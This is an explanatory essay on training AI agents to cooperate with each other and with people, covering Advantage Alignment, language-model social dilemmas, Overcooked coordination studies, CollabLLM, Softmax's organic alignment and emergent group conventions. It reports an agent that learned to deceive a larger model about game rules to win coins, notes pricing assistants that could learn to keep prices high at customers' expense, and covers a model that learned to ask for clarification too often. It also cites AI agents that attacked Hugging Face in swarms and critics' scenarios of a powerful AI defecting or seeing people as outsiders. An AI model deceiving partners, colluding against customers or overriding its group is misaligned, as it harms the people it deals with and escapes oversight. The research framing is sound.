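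Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a much cheaper way to get a similar effect. They replace the first agent's ordinary advantage at step t, written A₁, with:

A₁ + βγ × (discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages) × A₂

Here A₂ is the other agent's advantage at step t, and β sets the strength of the effect. The sign of the extra term depends on how the game has gone so far.

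| How the agent has done so far | Effect on actions that help the other agent | Effect on actions that hurt the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Well | More likely | Less likely |
| Badly | Less likely | More likely |

Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for Maya's AI and +2 for Owen's. If Maya's AI had an advantage of +2 in the previous round, the sum is 1.8 and the extra term is 0.9 × 1.8 × 2, or 3.24. The total is 2.24, so training encourages Maya's AI to cooperate even though its current advantage from cooperating is negative. If the previous advantage was −2, the total is −4.24, and training strongly discourages cooperation.

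Averaged over ten runs, agents trained this way learned to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma much like tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also tested them in the Coin Game, where an agent earns 1 for any coin it collects but loses 3 when the other agent collects a coin of the first agent's colour. The trained agents cooperated with each other and with an agent that always cooperates, and an agent that always defects couldn't exploit them.

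Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium. They present this as an advantage, because agents that have reached a stable outcome will stay there. But mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so although the method can steer agents away from it early in training, it can't get two agents that already always defect to stop.

### Language models in social dilemmas

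Language models begin with some knowledge of human cooperation, which the small networks in earlier experiments didn't have. Piche and colleagues tested whether this knowledge was enough to prevent defection. They trained models from several families on three games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the actions renamed A and B so that the models wouldn't recognise it.

In a new game called Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins each round. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. The agents exchange messages, then each claims a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, each gets a share in proportion to its claim. Both do best if they honestly say which hand they hold and the winner takes all the coins, since each will win about half the time.

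With ordinary reinforcement learning, every model family ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated less after training than before. In Trust-and-Split, the agents truthfully said which hand they held and then claimed all the coins anyway. Each agent got five coins, worth an average of 5.5 apiece, or 27.5 a round, when they could have had about 50.

Rewarding both agents for their combined total taught them to cooperate almost perfectly but left them defenceless. Piche and colleagues compared these agents with the greedy agents and with agents trained by Advantage Alignment, all based on the small model Qwen 2.5 7B.

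| Pairing in Trust-and-Split | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Combined reward with combined reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Combined reward with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with combined reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment gives up some cooperation for protection. Its agents also exploit a partner that cooperates unconditionally, so they aren't simply fair. Prompting an untrained model to follow a strategy like tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

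The researchers then trained new agents against opponents that could no longer learn. A 7-billion-parameter agent learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that they ran with little reasoning. The smaller agent sometimes claimed that scissors beats rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. Against an opponent trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned it the most.

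The training isn't reliable yet. In two of the eight runs with Qwen, the agents still turned greedy, and all three attempts with Olmo3 broke down and produced malformed text. Every game had just two players. Each agent's learning process also needs access to the other's advantages, so two rival companies would have to share information about their rewards during training, though the finished agents don't need it.

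### Working out who the other player is

Weis and colleagues got agents to cooperate without sharing that information. Their agents are small sequence models, which read the history of the game and predict what comes next. Such a model can adapt to its partner during a game without changing its weights, an ability researchers call in-context learning.

The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half of them against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy drawn at random. Each fixed policy consisted of five numbers, its chances of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had. Across ten runs, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

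Weis and colleagues explain this in steps, and tested each one separately:

1. Because partners vary, an agent learns to work out what its partner is doing and play the best reply within the same game.
2. An agent that adapts so readily can be exploited. A second agent learned to play so that the first did best by cooperating, while the second kept the larger share. Game theorists call this extortion.
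3. When two agents that had learned to extort played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating. Training then reinforced the cooperation.

Cooperation disappeared when the researchers told the agents at the start who they were playing, because the agents no longer needed to learn about their partner during the game. That learning had made cooperation worth encouraging. Cooperation also disappeared when the agents trained only against another learning agent.

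This may help explain why Piche and colleagues' agents still defected without the Advantage Alignment term, even though they played against earlier versions of themselves to add variety. Earlier versions of one agent are probably much more alike than policies drawn at random. Weis and colleagues hope their approach will carry over to large language models, which already learn in context, but they haven't tested this.

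### People outside the team

The two heater shops show what agents could do with these skills. Suppose each shop's assistant sets a price every week. At £48, they sell five heaters between them and make £70 each. If one cuts its price to £47, it sells all five and makes £135 that week. If the other then retaliates and both charge £28 from then on, they make £40 each a week. With γ at 0.9, cutting the price is worth £135 + £360, or £495, while keeping it at £48 is worth £700.

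Two assistants that had learned to reciprocate would therefore keep the price high, at £48. The same reciprocity that protects the farmers' well would hurt the shops' customers. Better credit assignment wouldn't help the customers either. If both assistants were trained on the shops' combined profit, it would only identify more accurately which one had let the price fall, and training would then teach that one to stop.

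The customers' gains affect the training only if the reward includes them. If the reward were the shops' profits plus the customers' gains, the same learning methods would favour a price of £28 over £48, because the total is higher at £28. Somebody would still have to decide to count the customers' gains, and find out how much a heater is worth to people who take no part in the training.

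## How can AIs and people be trained in the same scenarios?

The heater shops' customers have no effect on the pricing assistants' training because nobody plays the customers. A developer could change that by including the customers, or stand-ins for them, in the training scenario.

### Designing a shared scenario

Suppose Priya and Tom share an office with one meeting room, and each has an AI assistant that books it. A developer who wants to train both assistants in this setting has to decide:

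- who takes part, which could be just the assistants or also Priya and Tom
- what each participant knows, such as whether Tom's assistant can find out that Priya's client must leave at noon
- whose reward each assistant receives
- whether Priya and Tom appear in person, as imitations trained on records of people's behaviour, or as characters that a language model plays

The choice of reward alone can change what the assistants learn. Say the room is free for one hour in the morning and one in the afternoon. The morning is worth 10 to Priya and 6 to Tom, and the afternoon is worth 2 to Priya and 5 to Tom. Each assistant asks for one slot. If both ask for the same one, the booking system tosses a coin and gives the loser the other slot. The table shows what each person gets on average, with Priya's value first.

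| | Tom's assistant asks for the morning | Tom's assistant asks for the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's assistant asks for the morning | 6, 5.5 | 10, 5 |
| Priya's assistant asks for the afternoon | 2, 6 | 6, 5.5 |

If each assistant's reward is its own person's value, both learn to ask for the morning, because that is better for their person whatever the other assistant does, and the total value is 11.5. If the reward is the combined value, they learn to give Priya the morning and Tom the afternoon, for a total of 15. But Tom then gets 5 instead of 5.5, without having been consulted. His assistant would also keep giving way to any colleague's assistant that had learned to serve only its own person, much as Piche and colleagues' cooperative agents lost out to greedy ones.

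Letting the assistants message each other helps when they have a combined reward, because they need to know whose morning meeting is more important, but with separate rewards it gives each assistant a reason to exaggerate. Real people also react to what the assistants do. If Priya kept losing the morning slot, she might move her client to a video call, but an imitation trained on old booking records might never do this.

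### Agents that cook well with copies of themselves

Much of the early evidence on training AIs to work with people comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built it for this purpose in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and serve it. Each soup earns a shared reward of 20, so the cooks have no conflict of interest, but they can still get in each other's way or both go to fetch a plate.

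Developers have often trained game-playing agents by self-play, in which an agent plays against or alongside copies of itself. This has produced agents that can beat human experts at Go. Carroll and colleagues argue that self-play works in competitive games because an opponent's mistakes can only help the agent. In their example, an agent chooses a move that guarantees at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, an agent that expects its partner to play perfectly chooses a move that could earn 8 points, but gets only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

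To test this, they recorded people playing 12 to 17 games in each of five kitchens. They used half of the games to train an imitation of a human player for an agent to practise with, and the other half to train a second imitation for testing the agent. An agent that practised only with the first imitation tended to let it do all the work, so in most kitchens they started the agent on self-play and gradually switched it to practising with the imitation.

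Agents trained by self-play, or in a small population of other agents, scored very well with each other. But when paired with the imitation human used for testing, they did far worse than the agent trained with an imitation human. The researchers then recruited 60 people, who each played with one type of agent. The agent trained with an imitation human did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

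The advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, which the imitation couldn't do. They also left out games in which people, apparently to see what the agent would do, mostly got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance.

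One kitchen is a ring, so two cooks can avoid collisions by both going clockwise or both going anticlockwise. Each choice is a convention, one of several equally good ways of acting that works only if others follow it too. The self-play agents had usually settled on one direction, and when a person came the other way, they kept colliding until the person gave in. The agent that had practised with imitations was more flexible: it kept to the shorter route when carrying a plate, but tended to follow the person's choice when carrying onions.

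### Practising with varied partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, asked whether a wide enough range of artificial partners could replace the recordings of people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. The researchers train 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point. They keep three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained.
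2. They stop all 96 of these from learning any further, and train a new agent to play well with every one of them.

The different starting points lead to different conventions, and the earlier versions represent less skilled players. Because the partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them.

Including the less skilled partners in training made a big difference. The table shows the average number of soups per game with and without them.

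| Partner in the test | Trained with all three versions | Trained with only the fully trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a person | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Adding more partners helped only up to a point. With the imitation of a person, the score rose from 8.4 for 4 starting points to 10.6 for 32, but barely changed between 32 and 128.

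In the main test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. They served more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with imitations of people. They also preferred it as a partner, though only narrowly over the agent trained with imitations. That agent may have been at a disadvantage, since Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues did. Strouse and colleagues report that their imitations played better than the earlier ones in three kitchens and worse in two.

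The partners varied in skill and habits, but all had learned to earn the same reward, so they left out people with other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where tomato soup takes many extra moves. Partners trained for the highest score make only onion soup there, but a person who dislikes onions might still choose tomatoes. When one person did, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoiled the soup. Strouse and colleagues had warned that their method could produce poor partners if the reward didn't match how people approached the task.

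A later paper, *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), trains a network to generate many different partners for an agent to practise with. The network learns first from games played by simulated agents, then from a limited number played by people. The agent can therefore meet far more styles of play than the recorded games contain.

In the meeting-room example, this would mean training Tom's assistant with colleagues who want different things and book rooms in different ways. If the developer varied only how quickly the colleagues replied to messages, the assistant could keep moving people to slots they disliked.

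### A language model plays the user

In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied similar ideas to language models, whose partners talk to them. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness of RLHF, which usually rewards a model for each answer separately. This does little to encourage questions, because a question looks less helpful than a full answer.

CollabLLM rewards a reply for where the conversation goes next. The model writes a reply, and a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user for the next few turns. GPT-4o-mini knows what the user is trying to achieve, but the model in training has to find out. The researchers repeat this to get several possible continuations, and calculate:

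Reward for a reply = average over continuations of (task score + judge's rating − length penalty)

The task score measures success, such as whether the final code works. The judge, another language model, rates how engaging the conversation was on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to 1.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives complete code but guesses that the user wants common words removed. Another asks what the user wants. Suppose the question leads to working code in two of three continuations, with an average rating of 0.8 and an average penalty of 0.3. The question's reward is then 0.67 + 0.8 − 0.3, or 1.17. If the guess never leads to working code, and its average rating is 0.5 and penalty 0.4, its reward is 0.1. A judge that saw the two replies but not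 the continuations would probably prefer the guess because it looks more complete.

The researchers trained several versions of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares one of the best versions with the original model, and with the original model when told to ask questions.

| Task | Original | Told to ask questions | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to a target article) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
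| Code (% that works) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Maths (% correct) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% on these tasks relative to the middle column. The absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4.0 points.

GPT-4o-mini played the user in both training and these tests, so the scores could partly reflect how that model behaves. But the researchers also had 201 people each write a document with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model, and people took 10.4% less time than with the original. This is fairly good evidence that a model can stand in for a person during training, at least for this kind of task.

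The model also learned to ask too much. Some people complained that it asked for information they had already given. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

CollabLLM's simulated user has one goal, and the model only has to discover and serve it. If Priya and Tom shared an assistant, it could ask good questions and learn that they both wanted the morning, but that wouldn't settle who should get it.

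### Rewarding a model for the group's result

In *Compositional RL*, Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) train one model, Qwen 3.6 27B, in a group with three larger models. (They are a different team from the one behind *Dr. MAS*.) The larger models don't change during training, which avoids the problem of non-stationarity. The learner's reward depends only on the group's final answer, so it can earn full reward for a wrong answer that helps the others avoid a mistake, and nothing for a right answer that fails to persuade them.

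Feng and colleagues show that their method doesn't need the extra run of the group without the learner that counterfactual credit normally requires. Suppose the partners would average 0.3 on a question without the learner, and four attempts with the learner score 1, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting 0.3 from each score gives 0.7, 0.7, −0.3 and −0.3. Training then subtracts the average of these four numbers, 0.2, which gives 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Skipping the first subtraction would give the same result, because taking the same amount off every score doesn't change how far each is from the average.

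The researchers tried three ways for the models to work together on eight tasks, including science questions and drug design. The table gives the group's average score out of 100.

| How the group works | Learner untrained | Best result from rewarding the learner's own answers | Learner rewarded for the group's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the best answers | 57.2 | 58.8 | 62.0 |
| Debate | 57.4 | 60.3 | 61.4 |
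| Choose among several models' answers | 59.2 | 61.0 | 64.6 |

Training the learner on the group's result beat every alternative in 21 of the 24 combinations of task and method, and the group never did worse than with the untrained learner. Rewarding the learner's own answers usually helped the group too, but on one multilingual test it raised the learner's solo score by 6.2 points and lowered the group's by 3.6.

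The learner also seems to have picked up something general about working in a group. On olympiad problems the group hadn't trained on, a learner trained on group results raised the group's score by 7.5 points, while learners trained on their own answers lowered it by 20 to 25 points.

All the models in these groups have the same goal, and a computer can score the answer. The results don't show how the method would work with people, or with partners who disagree about what a good answer is. Feng and colleagues also warn that somebody could use the same training to make a model better at steering a group towards harm while looking harmless on its own.

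### Training agents that can message each other

OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message one another, and encourages them to achieve objectives together. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown described this approach in interviews that the newsletter Understanding AI summarised in 2026, and called it "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. Brown said the difficulty eased as the models became more capable and general, but he was guarded about what else OpenAI had changed.

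It isn't clear how much the training achieves. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Brown said he would give less than 10% of the credit to the use of many agents and the rest to the strength of the underlying model. He said 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also organised themselves into teams and divided up the work. Understanding AI notes that agents in such swarms are mostly copies of one another, and asks whether agents trained to be collaborative could be tricked when they meet outsiders. The Overcooked results give some reason for concern, because agents that practised with copies of themselves learned habits that suited the copies, and people had to work around those habits. Language models know much more about people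 than the Overcooked agents did, so they may adapt better, but this needs testing with outsiders, including people.

### Why a pointless rule can help

Agents in a shared scenario can also learn to follow rules and enforce them on each other. Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied this at DeepMind in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. They wanted to explain why human societies have so many rules that seem to serve no purpose, such as those about what to wear on one's head. In their simulation, agents start out knowing nothing and learn by trial and error how to move, earn reward, and comply with and enforce their group's rules. The researchers found that adding a "silly rule", which prohibits something harmless, can leave the whole group better off.

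The researchers' explanation is that silly rules give agents more practice at enforcing rules. Enforcement is a skill, because an agent has to notice that somebody has broken a rule and respond in the right way. Suppose agents break an important rule once in every 100 encounters, so a learner gets one chance to practise enforcement. If they also break a silly rule nine times in every 100, the learner gets ten chances. If the skill carries over from one rule to the other, the group gets better at enforcing the important rule, and agents gain less by breaking it. In a standard game-theory model, the players already know how to carry out every action, so a silly rule could only waste their effort.

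The result suggests that a developer could include minor rules in a shared scenario as practice. In the office, the assistants might learn to point out a booking with no title before they had to deal with one that pushed Tom out of his slot. But the benefit has to outweigh the time agents spend punishing harmless behaviour. The agents also learn to enforce whichever rules the group has, including pointless ones, so they don't learn from the training which rules are worth having.

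### Organic alignment

The company Softmax wants agents to learn shared goals by living in groups. Softmax's *Align to flourish* calls this organic alignment, and defines it as individuals who depend on each other taking on the flourishing of the whole group as a common goal. Its main example is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do very different jobs but both serve the organism.

Softmax trains agents by reinforcement in simple game-like worlds with many learners. It plans to proceed in stages:

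1. Agents learn to align with each other in small groups.
2. The groups act as larger, more capable agents.
3. The larger agents become the training environment for still more capable ones, and the cycle repeats.
4. Eventually, the agents become capable enough to enter into organic alignment with people.

Softmax contrasts organic alignment with what it calls hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. It argues that obedience works only until the person or the rules are wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter than whoever is in charge. Obedience would then work best with weak AI systems, where it matters least. Softmax expects organic alignment to improve with intelligence, because a smarter agent is better at working out how to fit into the group.

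Softmax has so far published more argument than evidence. Its *Essays and research* lists a mission statement from April 2025, an essay on "supercooperation" from April 2026, and two essays from October 2026, one on where trust in AI comes from and one comparing approaches to alignment. Softmax also offers tools for building shared worlds, which it calls coworlds. The titles and summaries on its list include no announcement that a group of agents has completed even the first stage.

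One of several objections critics raised in online discussions is that the agents might come to see people as outsiders, or even as parasites on the group. People join only at the last stage of Softmax's plan, after the agents have spent their whole training learning to care about a group with no people in it. Someone replying on Softmax's behalf argued that an AI can be safe only if it sees itself as part of human civilisation and wants that civilisation to flourish. This describes the result Softmax hopes for but doesn't explain how training among agents would produce it.

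Another objection is that cooperating may no longer be the best choice for members who become much more powerful than others. In the farmers' repeated game, cooperating earned more than defecting only because Owen's AI would retaliate against defection. If Maya's AI became powerful enough to prevent retaliation and Owen's AI kept cooperating, defecting would earn Maya's AI 4 in every round, or 40 in total, compared with 30 for cooperating. An agent that had learned to cooperate only because it earned more that way would then have reason to stop.

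Emmett Shear, Softmax's co-founder, replied that an agent that shares the group's goal finds it easier to stay aligned as it gets smarter. It still has to keep realigning itself, though, and can make a mistake at any step. He compared the failures of organic alignment to cancer and those of hierarchical alignment to coups. On this view, an AI that tries to take over everything has already become cancerous, so a healthy group needs members that try to stay aligned and something like an immune system to deal with those that don't. A critic answered that if attacking is much easier than defending, the immune system will offer only a false sense of security.

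In Shear's reply, organic alignment depends partly on defence, so he has to explain who could restrain an AI more capable than the rest of the group. The comparison with the body is also weaker than it appears. Cells in one body have almost the same genes, and most have no future without it, but people and AIs don't share a fate in this way. Softmax's own definition requires mutual dependence, which would end if AIs stopped needing people.

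Other critics pointed out that this kind of training can't produce an AI that reliably follows a given specification. Someone replying on Softmax's behalf agreed and said this was intentional, because any fixed specification will eventually be wrong. But without a written standard, it is hard to see how anyone outside Softmax could check whether a group of agents had become aligned.

### People are slow

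Strouse and colleagues trained each agent for a billion steps of Overcooked. In their study with people, 300 steps took a minute, so a person would have to play non-stop for more than six years to match that. The human games they recorded totalled 60,000 steps, or 3 hours and 20 minutes.

If 1,000 people shared the work, each would spend about 56 hours on it. At the rates the study paid, this would cost about $1.1 million for one agent in a very simple game, and the researchers would have to pay again for every repeat. The players would also be experts by the end, so the agent would have had little recent practice with beginners.

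Conversations have the same problem. CollabLLM needs several continuations of every reply it scores, and Wu and colleagues call collecting these from real people during training "costly and impractical". Nearly all the studies therefore train with stand-ins for people. The studies that do involve real people use them mainly to supply data beforehand or to test the result.

| Study | What the learner practises with | Where real people come in |
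|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | An imitation of a human player | Recorded games, then 60 testers |
| Strouse and colleagues | 96 artificial partners | 114 testers |
| Wu and colleagues | A language model playing the user | 201 testers |
| Feng and colleagues | Three other language models | Not in training or testing |
| Koster and colleagues | Other learning agents | Not in training |

More computing power won't necessarily fix the faults of simulated people. They represent some groups much better than others, and an AI can learn to exploit their mistakes during training. The imitations of people used in Overcooked also don't learn during a game, so an agent trained with them can't learn how a real person would adapt to it. Carroll and colleagues suggest periodically recording new games between people and the current agent, then retraining the imitation. This would keep the imitation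 closer to how people respond, and would need far fewer games with people than training with them throughout.

Another way to save people's time is to adjust the model's written instructions instead of its weights, because a person can change the instructions after seeing a single mistake. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in a system for organising a university seminar series. The organiser is a real person, and a language model plays the invited speakers. A simulated day takes one or two minutes, so the organiser can rehearse weeks of emails before sending a real one.

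In one example, a simulated professor asks to speak by video. No existing rule covers this, so the system stops and asks the organiser, who allows it. The system then adds a rule for future requests. Ten people tried the system over two days. They became more comfortable handing over tasks and relied on it more, but still wanted control when something unexpected happened. Their greater reliance doesn't show that the reliance was justified, but Long and colleagues also tried the system in three deployments where real recipients could reply.

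DoubleAgents puts a real person on only one side of the scenario. The organiser can write a short description of each simulated speaker, such as a famous professor who rarely answers emails. If Priya rehearsed her room bookings this way, the simulated Tom would be based on her description and might give up the morning far more readily than the real Tom.

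## What does it mean for many AIs to be consistent with one another?

However a developer trains an AI system, it will sooner or later meet people and systems that had no part in its training. One might hope that AIs would at least be consistent with one another, but that can mean three different things:

- One model keeps the same standard in every role and with every partner.
- Separately trained systems follow compatible conventions.
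- A population's shared behaviour stays close to what its members would do alone.

(Voting theorists also use the word, for conditions on how a rule combines people's preferences.)

Suppose two companies supply delivery robots to a hospital, where the robots often meet in narrow corridors. The table shows how each demand can fail while the other two hold.

| What the robots do | Same standard everywhere | Compatible conventions | Group stays close to its members |
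|---|---|---|---|
| One company's robots always keep left, and the other's always keep right | Yes | No | Yes |
| All keep left, but they stop for doctors and push past cleaners | No | Yes | Yes |
| All keep left, and all race along the corridors, though each would go slowly alone | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last row, every robot follows the same rule everywhere. It matches the speed of the robots around it, or goes slowly if there are none. Once a few robots speed up, the rest follow, and nothing in the rule makes them slow down again.

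Robots that met all three demands could still do harm. If they all used the same faulty map, they might all park in front of the same fire exit.

In the experiments on teams, some models failed the first demand because they kept to a written standard less closely in a team than alone. There is less evidence on whether the partner's identity matters. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, told language models that they were playing either an identical copy or "another person". What the models were told about their partner changed their written reasoning a good deal but had little effect on their results. The games only involved naming things such as letters or cities, so they don't show whether a model would be as honest with a stranger as with a copy of itself.

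### Conventions for strangers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the second demand with a game of ten levers. Two players who have never met each pull one lever, without communicating. If both pull the same lever, they score 1 for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they score nothing.

Suppose two agents each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9. Two copies of an agent trained together by self-play will settle at random on one of the nine levers that give 1. They coordinate perfectly with each other, but an agent trained separately in the same way has probably settled on a different lever. Agents from separate training runs match one time in nine, so their average reward is about 0.11. They would do much better with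 the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both tell apart from the rest. Self-play never finds this solution, since partners that trained together can always get 1 instead.

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, relies on the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1. The agent still trains with a copy of itself, but the method shuffles the labels separately for each player at the start of every game. It looks for the policy π that maximises:

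average over all symmetries φ of J(π, φ(π))

Here J is the expected reward, and φ(π) is the same policy after relabelling. If the agent always pulls lever 3, its relabelled copy is equally likely to pull any of the nine levers that pay 1, so the average reward is 1/9. Swapping the 0.9 lever with another would change the payoffs, so no symmetry can move it, and pulling it always earns 0.9. By this reasoning, Other-Play would choose this lever even if it paid only 0.12.

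Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the designer of the other agent can't do better than to use it too. They assume that the levers have no labels both designers could rely on.

They then tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about a card's colour or number. The maximum score is 25 points. Agents trained by self-play give the hints private meanings. In one badly matched pair, a hint about a certain colour meant "discard your first card" to one agent and "play your second card" to the other. Since swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, Other-Play shuffles them during training, which makes such codes harder to form.

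The table shows the average scores of 12 agents trained by each method. The extra task was to predict whether each card was safe to play or discard.

| Training | With the partner from training | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with the extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

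A developer who looked only at the first column of scores would think all four methods were equally good. The extra task alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, so AIs can reach compatible conventions without relying on the symmetry argument.

Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an Other-Play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a self-play agent, averaging 9.15. This is encouraging, but 15.75 is well below the 22.07 that Other-Play agents score with each other. Skill may explain part of the difference, since none of the players was an expert.

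The symmetry argument fails when labels mean something to people. If two people will win a prize for naming the same side of a coin, they usually both say heads. Other-Play can't do better than chance here, because heads and tails are interchangeable under the rules. If somebody numbered the levers and most people pulled number 1, an agent paired with a person should pull number 1 too. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is for players who share no such associations. Language models have presumably learned many of these associations from human writing, so the method may be less useful for them.

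The designer also has to supply the symmetries in advance. *OvercookedV2* (2025) points out that no single list works for the cooking game from the previous section, because the symmetries depend on the kitchen's layout. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) uses a two-round lever game to show that two Other-Play agents can also fail to match when several solutions are equally good. Suppose there are two identical levers and the players match in the first round. In the second, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Both plans work equally well, and renaming the levers doesn't turn one into the other. The agents will therefore fail to match if one learned to repeat and the other learned to switch, so they need to break such ties in the same way.

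### How a group settles on a convention

Agents that meet repeatedly can develop a convention without a designer's help. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with groups of 24 copies of one language model. In each game, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five games and wasn't told it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

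No letter is better than another in this game, but the groups settled on some letters much more often than others. Sometimes the members already had a preference. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, every group settled on A, which most agents picked in their first game. But the groups could be biased even when their members showed no measurable preference at first. When the only choices were Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, 48.7% in their second and 56.3% in their third.

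The difference comes from how the agents react to their history. An agent that has failed to match twice, playing M and then Q, plays M next 84.8% of the time. An unbiased agent would be just as likely to play Q after failing with Q and then M, but this one does so only 45.1% of the time. Testing an agent before its first game can't reveal this bias, but a developer could find it in a single agent by giving it invented histories.

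Ashery and colleagues also let groups settle on one of two letters and then added agents that always played the other. The whole group switched once these agents made up a large enough share, which ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model and on which letter the group had been using. In similar experiments with people, about 25% was enough. Some Llama 3.1 groups gave up the less favoured letter without any such agents. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and each group used copies of a single model, so these percentages may not apply to newer models or mixed groups.

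### Group size

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeated the game with pairs of words and groups of many sizes. To avoid running thousands of language models at once, they measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five games. They then simulated the groups from these probabilities.

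Researchers found three ways in which a group's preference can differ from its members' preferences. Their examples come from groups of 24 agents running on Llama 3.1 or GPT-4o.

| Difference | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | The group favours the same word as its members, but more strongly | "Mexican" over "American" |
| New bias | The members are neutral, but the group favours one word | "African" over "White" |
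| Reversal | The group favours the word its members were less likely to choose | "gay" over "straight" |

The words are only labels in a matching game, so these results don't show how the groups would treat the people the words describe.

Larger groups were more predictable. A few lucky early matches can decide the result in a small group, but in a larger one the luck averages out and the result depends on slight tendencies in how the agents react to their history. As Flint and colleagues increased the size of the GPT-4o groups, the share that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100%. The size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In a few cases, large groups never agreed.

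This makes groups difficult to test. Llama agents favoured "straight" individually, and groups reversed this preference only when they had six or more agents, so a developer who tested five would have missed it. One model's results also can't be used to predict another's. The four models had nearly the same individual tendencies for "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

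### How conformity can trap a group

The agents in these games earned points for matching. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), agents got no reward for agreeing but often followed the majority anyway. Each group had 50 copies of a model, each supporting opinion A or opinion B. At every step, the researchers picked an agent at random, showed it what all the others supported and asked it to choose. The agents had no memory and couldn't see their own earlier choice.

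Let m be the number of agents supporting A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 when the group is evenly split and −1 when everyone supports B. The researchers found that this formula fitted almost all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions they tested:

Chance of choosing A = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The parameter β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures which opinion they favour in an evenly split group. If h is positive, they favour A.

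The table works this out for β = 2, with a weak and a strong preference for A.

| Share now supporting A | Chance the next agent chooses A, weak preference (h = 0.2) | Chance the next agent chooses A, strong preference (h = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 83% |
| 40% | 50% | 69% |
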